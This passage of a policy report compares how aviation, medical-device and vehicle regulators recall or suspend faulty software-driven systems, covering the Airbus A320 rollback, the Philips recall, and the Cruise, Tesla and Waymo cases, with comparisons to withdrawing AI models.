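EASA issued that directive on 28 November, and it took effect the next day. The FAA sent American operators a matching directive that incorporated the European text by reference. Within hours, the manufacturer's request had become an enforceable duty in both Europe and the United States. In a published version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA counted 2,007 American-registered aircraft within the directive's scope, of which about 550 might need the work. Three hours of labour on each would cost American operators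 $140,250 in total. Airlines could fly an affected aircraft to a repair base, but only without passengers and for no more than three flights.

The work affected around 6,000 aircraft worldwide. The press called it a recall, although nothing went back to Airbus. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) described the software fix as essentially a reversal of a recent update, a job that took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. The authorities hadn't grounded the type as a whole, so any A320 with a sound version of the software could keep flying. The work still caused disruption because airlines had to schedule thousands of short jobs over the same weekend.

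Once an airline had removed the faulty version, L104, from an aircraft, it could not reinstall it there. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), a permanent rule, replaced the emergency directive in July 2026 after a two-week public consultation. The emergency directive had accepted only the older version, L103+. The new one kept the ban on reinstalling L104 but also accepted any version later than L103+ that Airbus had cleared for installation and that didn't have the fault. A rule that names one safe version needs this kind of update, or it will eventually stop operators from installing improvements.

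The Airbus software rollback is the closest that aviation comes to rolling back an AI model. It was slower to carry out than OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update, because each airline had to do part of the work itself, but unlike OpenAI's it came with a lasting prohibition. It also relied on each software version having its own part number, which let airlines establish which version an aircraft carried and let inspectors check.

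A rollback couldn't fix the 737 MAX, because MCAS was part of the design that the FAA had originally approved. Several commenters told the FAA that the aircraft shouldn't keep MCAS at all. Others, including families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight, had fundamental concerns about its design and about whether it would be available after a failure. The FAA replied that MCAS made the aircraft handle as FAA regulations require at high angles of attack, so removing it would have created a separate compliance problem. A rollback needs an earlier version that was safe and legal. Airlines flying the A320 had one ready to load, which must have made it much easier for EASA to act on a preliminary finding.

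### Relying on the manufacturer's analysis

In both cases the regulator started from the manufacturer's account of its own product. The FAA based its 2018 directive on Boeing's analysis, and EASA based its directive on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. In its report, the House committee attributed the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX to "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The report is partisan, written by the committee's Democratic staff, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records and from interviews with officials. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the original approval had complied with the rules. The committee argued that if a compliant design could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to change.

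Regulators would find it hard to do without the manufacturer's analysis, because nobody else knows the design as well, and in the Airbus case the company's findings led to a faster halt in flights. The danger is that a manufacturer can leave out something the regulator has no other way of finding, as Boeing did with its simulator result. The FAA made its own alarming estimate of 15 crashes, but it relied largely on unverified assumptions about how pilots would react.

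A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the method behind that estimate and made 13 recommendations for improving it. According to The Columbian, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, although that analysis had prompted the review.

Congress changed the approval process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, which would cover MCAS. The FAA has long let some of a manufacturer's employees do approval work on its behalf. Under the Act, it must approve those employees individually, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. These changes should make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous system from the regulator. They don't set a level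 of risk at which the FAA must ground an aircraft, so the FAA could still lawfully respond to another estimate of 15 crashes by changing the manual.

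## Medical devices: the Philips breathing-machine recall

American recall law puts its duties on the companies that make and sell medical devices, and it leaves most of the decisions to them. A patient can legally keep using a recalled device, whereas an airline can't legally keep flying a grounded aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can order a recall but last did so in 1992. In June 2021 Philips Respironics, the breathing-equipment business of the Dutch company Philips, began a recall that affected 15 million ventilators and sleep-therapy machines worldwide. Almost three years later a court order settled what the company owed its patients and when it could sell new machines in the United States.

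### Reports, corrections and recall classes

The FDA learns about dangerous devices mostly from other people's reports. Under Part 803 of its regulations, a manufacturer must report any event that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA receives between two and four million reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

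A manufacturer's duty to report depends on its own judgment of whether an event points to its device. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspected a maker of warming blankets for hypothermia patients and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people. The company hadn't reported the burns. It began a recall in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent it a warning letter.

In device law, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers in breach of the laws it enforces. A correction can be a repair, new instructions or a software update, so many recalled devices stay in the hospital or the patient's home. Under Part 806, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. A company that knows of a fault but does nothing does not trigger this deadline, although it may be breaking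 the separate duty to report injuries. No federal rule comparable to Part 806 applied when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025.

The FDA then assigns each recall to a class. The shares below are GAO's, for recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Recall class | Risk from using the device | Example | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 9% |
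| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Replacement joints in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation | 88% |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packaging | 3% |

Class I is the most serious class of recall, but the FDA numbers devices in the opposite order, with class III as the most dangerous. The FDA classifies a recall after it has started, and in 2024 it took an average of 32 business days to classify a class I recall. In the meantime the company follows its own plan, called a recall strategy. The FDA can recommend changes to the strategy but can't require them.

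A company's first correction can therefore turn out to be too mild. In 2022 the FDA warned health workers about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers new advice on what to do if that happened. It updated the instructions again in January 2024. It did not tell customers to remove the tubes and stop using them until July 2024, after 77 complaints, including reports of brain injury and death. The FAA made a similar choice in 2018, when it responded to the first 737 MAX crash by changing the flight manual.

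### The power to order a recall

Section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA its strongest recall power. As the Federal Register summarises it, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order manufacturers, importers, distributors or retailers to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The order stops supply at once, as an FAA emergency order does, but the FDA can require a recall of devices already in use only after giving the company an opportunity for a hearing. It can also cancel the order at that stage.

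A company under a mandatory recall must also check that its notices arrived and send the FDA regular progress reports. In a voluntary recall, the FDA only requests the reports, and the company doesn't always have to make that check. *21 CFR Part 810* sets out the procedure for mandatory recalls.

In 1990 Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls of medical devices. The FDA has used it four times, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. It didn't publish its detailed procedures until November 1996, in FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1996), and it has never ordered a recall under them. GAO counted 3,934 recalls over five years, all of them officially voluntary. The manufacturer found the problem in 3,788 of these and the FDA in 145. In the remaining case, the FDA formally asked for a recall and the manufacturer agreed.

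There is some evidence that companies recall devices because they know the FDA could force them to. The Gray Sheet's *Device Cease Distribution/Notification Order Procedures Allow for 11th-Hour Negotiations*, a trade report on the 1996 rule, noted that companies could negotiate informally before the FDA issued an order. The threat of an order can therefore have an effect that outsiders don't see. The FDA also told GAO about a dispute in which a manufacturer proposed to change a device's instructions and the agency wanted the device removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences.

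But the FDA's power to order recalls can't explain most of them. The condition for using it is worded almost exactly like the definition of a class I recall, and only 350 of the 3,934 recalls were in class I. For the others, the FDA would normally have had no grounds for a mandatory order. Even for class I recalls, the procedure takes a lot of time and staff, officials told GAO, and manufacturers presumably know this.

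Other pressures apply more widely. The FDA can ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction against a company that keeps selling an unlawful device, and injured patients can sue. Nobody can measure how much each pressure contributes, because every American manufacturer faces all of them at once. Companies keep a good deal of control over when a "voluntary" recall starts and how it runs, but they are not free to do nothing.

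### Ten years of complaints, then a recall

Philips had fitted the machines with polyurethane foam to reduce noise and vibration. The foam could break down into black particles and invisible chemicals that patients could inhale or swallow. Between 2011 and April 2021, the company sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to this problem, none involving an injury or death, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*. ProPublica and its partner news organisations found that Philips had received thousands more complaints before the recall and hadn't notified the FDA of them.

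Philips told the FDA in April 2021 that it intended to act, and filed its formal report of a correction or removal in June, when the recall began. The FDA classified the recall as Class I in July. By the end of September 2023, the agency had received more than 116,000 reports about the devices since April 2021, including 561 reports of death.

Neither 30 nor 116,000 is a good measure of the harm. The FDA cautions that such reports can't usually establish how common a problem is or what caused it, because people under-report, make mistakes and don't verify that the device was responsible. Publicity probably accounts for much of the increase, and the company also reviewed its old records. Medtech Insight's *FDA Adds More MDRs, Deaths, To Philips Ventilator Tally* reports that Philips said its test results showed the sleep machines were safe. But the low early number mattered more to the FDA,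 because thirty reports in ten years, none involving an injury, gave it little reason to look at the foam.

On 10 March 2022, nine months after the recall began, the FDA decided that Philips had not done enough to notify people and issued an order under section 518(a). According to the FDA's record of the case, Philips had to ask its suppliers for the contact details of everyone who had received a recalled machine, and then write to each person within 30 days of receiving the details. Alternatively, it could obtain proof that the supplier had passed on the notice. It also had to publish its foam test results, because the information on its website was too vague for doctors to judge the risk of continued use.

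Over three years the FDA moved through most of its legal tools without reaching the mandatory recall:

| Legal tool | What it requires of the company | Use in the Philips case |
|---|---|---|
| Part 806 report | Tell the FDA about a correction or removal within 10 working days | Filed in June 2021 |
| Section 518(a) order | Notify users, suppliers and health professionals | Issued on 10 March 2022 |
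| Section 518(b) order | Submit a plan to repair, replace or refund devices | Proposed on 2 May 2022; the 2024 court order covered the same ground |
| Section 518(e) order | Stop distribution and notify users, then recall if the FDA so orders | Not used |
| Court injunction | Whatever the court orders | Agreed by Philips and entered on 9 April 2024 |

### Patients without a replacement

Many of the recalled devices were continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machines, which blow air at a steady pressure to keep a sleeping person's airway open. Others were ventilators. Doctors and patient groups told the FDA that some patients could face significant risks if they gave up a recalled machine without an adequate alternative. The American Association for Respiratory Care similarly advised that, with supplies limited, the benefit of continuing to use a device might outweigh the risk.

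Replacements were slow to arrive. In September 2021 Philips said it intended to finish repairing and replacing machines in about 12 months. That same month the FDA added CPAP and related machines to its device shortage list, where they stayed until July 2023. Philips could no longer supply its own customers with safe machines just as millions of them needed one, and other manufacturers had to make up the difference.

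There were too few replacement machines for everyone, and the FDA told Philips that supplying them first come, first served might leave those at greatest risk waiting. Philips let patients submit more information through its website to ask for priority.

Some of the repaired machines had new faults. In certain ventilators, the replacement silicone foam could come loose and block the air inlet, and Philips found particles in the air path of others. Some repaired sleep machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver the wrong prescription or no therapy. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Federal court, Philips Respironics enter consent decree* that Philips pulled more than 13,000 reworked devices in early 2023.

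It was also hard to tell how far the repair and replacement work had got. Philips' website listed 2.46 million new replacement devices and repair kits. In April 2023 the FDA pointed out that this included kits the company had sent to its own repair centres, so considerably fewer machines had reached American patients. A year later Philips (2024) said it had dealt with more than 99% of "actionable registered" sleep machines worldwide, which leaves out machines whose owners never registered them.

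These problems apply to any system that people depend on. O'Brien and colleagues advise arranging fallbacks before withdrawing an AI model, and that advice would have been equally useful here. Device law can make a company notify its users and stop selling, but it can't supply replacement ventilators.

### What Philips had to show before selling again

Philips began talks with the FDA and the Justice Department in July 2022, after an FDA inspection of its factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania. In April 2024 the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that Philips had broken manufacturing rules and had failed to give the FDA required information about certain corrections or removals. Five days later a federal court in Pennsylvania entered a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to.

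The decree, as described in FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*, restricts the company from making and distributing devices at its Pennsylvania and California facilities until it meets these conditions:

1. Philips has completed the repairs, replacements and refunds in a plan agreed with the FDA.
2. It complies with the rules on manufacturing quality, on reporting corrections and removals, and on reporting injuries and malfunctions.
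3. The FDA has confirmed in writing that it complies.

The third condition makes the decree stricter than the rule for a reactor that has shut down because of a broken pump. In that case, the operator itself decides whether the reactor may restart. The decree also names Philips' chief executive, Roy Jakobs, and other individuals as defendants. A court can punish a breach of the decree as contempt.

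Some of the decree's terms are meant to avoid worsening the shortage. Philips may continue to supply certain devices that the FDA considers medically necessary, along with parts and accessories for machines that people already own. It generally can't export its replacement models unless it has served the registered American patients waiting for them, is meeting the plan's deadlines, and holds enough stock for the next 12 months of American demand.

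An independent expert must also review the tests on the new silicone foam. The FDA had accepted the foam based partly on Philips' own tests from June 2021. Its inspectors later learned that a similar device sold abroad had failed a safety test for the release of certain chemicals. Like the FAA with Boeing's simulator session, the FDA had relied on a manufacturer that held a relevant result the agency hadn't seen.

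The trade publication HME Business reported that Philips had decided not to resume selling hospital ventilators, certain home ventilators, oxygen concentrators and sleep diagnostic products. Philips said the decree did not affect its return to markets outside the United States.

### How well the FDA follows up

A recall formally ends when the FDA decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. The FDA aims to decide within three months of the company reporting that it has finished. GAO found that the FDA missed this target in 74% of cases. Class I recalls took an average of 263 business days, about a year, from completion to closure. Industry groups complained that a recall that stays open after the repair can steer patients away from a device that now works.

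The oversight steps the FDA skips during a recall are more worrying than the delays at the end. Officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to review companies' progress reports or to check in person that hospitals had received a recall notice and followed it. They gave priority to the most dangerous recalls and to the early stages of recalls. In late 2024 the agency began hiring three more recall staff, along with a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze stopped the hiring and the contract was cancelled.

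GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees the FDA, work out how many staff the agency needs to oversee recalls, and the department agreed. GAO also recommended assessing whether the FDA should be able to impose changes on a company's voluntary recall strategy, but the department said only that it would consider this. Officials warned that without more staff they might not be able to use such a power. Since November 2024 the FDA has moved faster on some potentially high-risk recalls by publishing early alerts before classifying them, and 24x7, a trade magazine, reported that the agency expanded the programme in September 2025.

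### The European counterpart

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses different terms for a similar process. A manufacturer that acts to reduce the risk from a device already on the market carries out a field safety corrective action, and must tell users about it in a field safety notice. National authorities publish these notices, which cover anything from a labelling error to a malfunctioning algorithm. If an authority finds that a device presents an unacceptable risk, it can require the manufacturer to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can act itself if the manufacturer doesn't.

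European notices may also be a useful early warning outside Europe. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for notices about 903 AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States. Of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices, seven had been recalled in the United States, compared with 22 of the 826 that had no reported problem in either the notices or the FDA's database.

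### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Medicine is one of the few fields in which AI systems are already subject to enforceable recall rules. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

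In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had been the subject of 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies.

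The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate recall, so one fault across a product line could count several times. The range for public companies is wide, from 2.4 to 14.6, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. "AI-enabled" also covers scanners and other machines that contain AI, and some of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards that may have been unrelated to the AI. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software and hardware had been recalled, against 2.1% of software sold on its own.

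Their study also gives weaker support to the idea that missing clinical evidence leads to recalls. Of the devices with no clinical performance study, 7.8% had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, missing information about such studies was associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. They also found more recalls among devices with reported problems in how people used them, though that estimate was uncertain too. They suggest such problems can happen when a hospital uses a device in a setting unlike the one its makers tested.

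Lee and colleagues left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, which is probably the most important limit on using their numbers to judge AI. If a company retrains a model and sends out the new version, the old version's faults may never appear in the recall records. Part 806 still requires a report if the company made the change to reduce a risk to health, but the company is the first to judge whether that was the purpose.

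### Updates approved in advance

A change to a medical device can require a new FDA application, which is a problem for AI developers who may want to retrain a model often. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A company describes future updates in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, summarised by Ropes & Gray (2024). It issued a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), in August 2025.

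Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: the changes the company intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if each new version finds at least as many strokes as the previous one on a fixed set of test scans. The company could immediately release a retrained version that met this condition. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new submission.

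The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA itself says its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. A plan becomes binding through the FDA's authorisation of a particular device, much as the NRC's model specifications bind a reactor only once they are in its licence.

General-purpose AI models have nothing like this. If ChatGPT had been a medical device with a plan requiring every update to match the previous version on HealthBench, OpenAI couldn't have released its October 2026 update under that plan, because the new version scored lower. The company would have run the tests itself before release. Recall law would still have applied to an update that passed the tests and then harmed patients, and the company would still have had to notice the harm, report it and decide whether to start a recall.

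## Driverless and assisted cars: the Cruise suspension and the Tesla Autopilot recall

Driverless and driver-assisted cars are among the few AI systems whose operating state the law already controls. California requires companies to have a permit to run driverless taxis, and can suspend it without notice. It suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023, after one of the company's cars moved forward with a pedestrian underneath it. Federal recall law also covers ordinary cars and works more slowly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, by sending them new software, and the cars stayed on the road throughout.

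### Permits and recalls

Whether a car needs a permit depends on how much of the driving its software does. Engineers rank automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving itself, at least in certain conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, as revised in April 2026, requires one for Levels 3 to 5 and excludes driver assistance, so it doesn't cover Autopilot, which Tesla classes as Level 2.

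To qualify for the permit they need before carrying the public, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe, and describe the evidence for it.

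The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new vehicle technology in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates when something seems to have gone wrong.

The recall duties come from sections 30118 to 30120 of title 49 of the US Code. Once either the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. Part 573 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out what the manufacturer must report to NHTSA and how soon.

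### What Cruise showed the regulator

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, knocking them into the path of a Cruise car that was driving itself. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, dragging them about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and the company didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended two of Cruise's permits with immediate effect, one for carrying the public and one for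 testing without a driver.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for each suspension, the car's behavior and the company's. The finding about the car was tentative. The DMV wrote that the car's second movement might have caused further injury, and that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The finding about the company, which didn't depend on engineering analysis, was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that the omission had hindered the DMV's assessment of whether the cars were safe.

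That second ground fills a gap left by the aircraft and device rules. Boeing and Philips each held a worrying test result that the regulator apparently hadn't seen, and neither omission stopped anyone from using the product. In California, misrepresenting a vehicle's safety is itself grounds for suspension, so the DMV can stop a fleet before it has worked out what is wrong with the software. This seems right, because the company under investigation owns the cameras and logs. However, the order gives only the DMV's account, and it took effect before any hearing. Cruise had 60 days to request one, but a request wouldn't have paused the suspension.

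The DMV suspended driverless testing even though the car in the crash had been running under the permit for public service, because it reasoned that Cruise's test cars might behave the same way. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The testing rules left the department no discretion once it found that safety on the road required action. They said it "shall immediately suspend or revoke" the permit. The FAA had no such obligation after the Lion Air crash.

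The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies, and until then police could impound any car it ran under a suspended permit. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates driverless cars. In the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city welcomed the suspension and again asked the commission to reverse its decision to let driverless services expand without limit.

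### Coming to a safe stop

A car that pulls over after a collision is usually doing the right thing. Driverless cars need an equivalent of a reactor's safe shutdown, which the industry calls the minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Modified Regulatory Text* (2020) defined it as a low-risk condition that a vehicle automatically enters when its driving system fails, or when a human driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. The 2026 rules also let remote staff trigger it.

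A company applying for a permit in California must describe the conditions it built the car for, such as road types, speeds and weather, and certify that the car can't drive itself outside the area and conditions it has disclosed. It must also describe what the car does if it ends up outside them. For Levels 4 and 5, where the car can't rely on a human to take over, the company must explain how the car will come to a complete controlled stop if a failure endangers people, moving a safe distance out of traffic as far as practicable. The company officer or other person who completes these documents signs them under penalty of perjury.

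Suppose a company's permit excludes dense fog, and one of its driverless taxis meets dense fog on a coastal road. The car must recognise the change, find somewhere to stop and alert the company's staff. The DMV doesn't issue an order or even need to know. The software both detects the change and responds to it, as automatic devices do to protect a reactor's safety limits, and the law makes the company commit to the trigger and response beforehand. The same need arises when an authority changes the route. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that officials may divert a driverless truck onto a road its maker never planned for, and that the truck may then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

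The Cruise crash shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Moving out of the traffic lane is normally safer than stopping in it, but here the car should have stayed where it was. A rule requiring cars to stop at once would also cause trouble, because a car stopped in a lane can block a fire engine.

Since 1 July 2026, companies operating Level 4 and 5 light vehicles have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Their remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs or let someone at the scene move it. Companies must also report each quarter on incidents in which their driverless cars became immobilised.

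### California's graded powers

The 2023 rules gave the DMV few options between leaving a company alone and suspending its permit. The 2026 revision adds restrictions as an option, similar to the intermediate measures that O'Brien and colleagues listed for AI models.

| Measure | Examples of triggers | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A problem that doesn't call for a full suspension | 30 days, or none if there is an imminent hazard | Fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person on board |
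| Suspension with notice | Unreasonable risk; misleading information in any submission; failure to answer the DMV's questions | 30 days | Affected cars must stop driving themselves when the suspension takes effect |
| Immediate suspension | Imminent hazard; misrepresentation about safety; an open federal recall of the driving system | None | Affected cars must stop driving themselves at once |

The revision also changed a ground the DMV had used against Cruise. In 2023 the DMV could suspend a permit immediately if it judged that the cars weren't safe for public operation. It must now find an imminent hazard, which is probably harder to show, although it can still suspend a permit immediately for misrepresentation. A company under immediate suspension has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. The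 company must also tell the owners of affected vehicles that its permit is suspended, and why.

California's rules specify when a stopped system may run again, which Perez found AI laws leave open. The company describes how it has dealt with the deficiencies, the department verifies this, and the department must lift the suspension once it is satisfied. The regulator therefore makes the decision, but the rules are vague about the evidence. Unlike the FAA's list for the 737 MAX, they don't specify a test that a repaired system has to pass.

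Two other duties apply without any suspension. When local emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, the company must, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The manufacturer of a car that someone owns or leases must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the latest safety updates that the manufacturer has validated and released. An owner who hasn't installed an update can still drive the car by hand if it has a steering wheel. The A320 directive worked in much the same way.

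### Two million Teslas, none off the road

No comparable rule applied to Autopilot. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The agency moved to a deeper engineering analysis in June 2022. In a series of meetings in late 2023, it told Tesla that it expected a voluntary recall.

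The result was recall 23V-838. According to Tesla's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company didn't agree with the agency's analysis but decided on 5 December, the day after their last meeting, to recall the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. The recall was voluntary in much the same sense as American medical device recalls.

Tesla's recall filing covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. It described the defect as a weakness in the controls meant to keep drivers attentive, which in some circumstances might not prevent misuse. The steering itself hadn't failed, but a driver could stop paying attention or fail to notice that Autosteer had switched off. NHTSA later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency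 had reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update, which cars download without a garage visit. It made the visual alerts more prominent, changed how drivers switch Autosteer on, and added checks outside motorways and near traffic lights. It could also bar drivers from Autosteer after repeated inattention. Tesla filed its report on 12 December, a week after deciding on the recall, and planned to start sending the update at about the same time. It planned to post letters to owners on 10 February 2024, 60 days after the filing, so many cars would have the fix before their owners received the letter.

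Tesla's recall took no cars off the road. Some had to wait for a later version of the update, and Tesla's filing didn't ask their owners to stop using Autosteer in the meantime. Switching it off would have burdened those owners far less than the Philips recall burdened patients, because a Tesla without Autosteer is still a working car. Tesla could argue that attentive drivers benefited from the system and that the defect lay in how some people used it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Autosteer on for most drivers, but a weaker one for cars still waiting for the additional controls.

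NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled Teslas (98.8%) had received the remedy by the end of 2025. Almost 90% had it by the end of the first full quarter. Philips took nearly three years to claim a similar figure for its registered sleep machines. An over-the-air recall reaches cars very quickly, but the percentage counts only installations and doesn't measure whether drivers now pay attention.

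NHTSA soon had doubts about the remedy, and on 25 April 2024 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update, 20 of which it lists, and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, which airlines could not do with the A320 software. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion to the inquiry.

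### When an update counts as a recall

In the same document, NHTSA asked why other Tesla updates that seemed to address its concerns weren't part of the recall. The question matters for any software regulator because software companies change their products all the time. A change becomes a recall remedy when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that it corrects a safety defect.

Classifying a software update as a recall has legal consequences. The company must describe the defect to NHTSA, notify owners and report how many vehicles it has fixed. It also makes a specific promise that NHTSA can check later. An ordinary update might change the same code without creating any of these obligations.

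NHTSA doesn't treat every software problem the same way. After Tesla updated its software, the agency closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). The inquiry covered nearly 2.6 million cars. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, mostly at low speed and with minor damage, and no injuries. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the agency also closed an investigation into a loss of power steering, which Tesla had already recalled about 376,000 cars to fix remotely.

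By contrast, Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that the agency had recently raised a third inquiry, into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. These outcomes are broadly consistent with the severity of the harm, but they depend on the agency's judgement in each case. No published figure separates a fault that needs a recall from one that an ordinary update can fix.

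### Waymo and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo went through the same sequence. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Nobody was hurt, but Austin's school district counted 19 cases, including one moments after a child had crossed in front of the car, and Atlanta's counted six.

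*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This design caused the fault, because a car waiting behind a bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo finished installing the fix on all its cars on 17 November and filed its recall in December. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* put the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067, but NHTSA has since used 2,895. The Austin district told CBS News that it had recorded a twentieth violation after the date Waymo said it had solved the problem.

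KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district had also asked Waymo to stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when children were travelling. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or was planning another fix. The district's letter was only a request, but in California the DMV could make the same limit enforceable through its power to shorten a company's operating hours.

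Waymo had a serious argument for keeping its cars running. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and notes that two independent analyses supported its general claim that its cars are safer. If that is right, suspending the whole fleet would put some passengers into more dangerous cars, just as a reactor shutdown can add risk. The argument doesn't extend to school buses, where a law-abiding human driver would have done better. Limiting the cars' operation during school hours would have kept most of the safety benefit and removed most of the danger.

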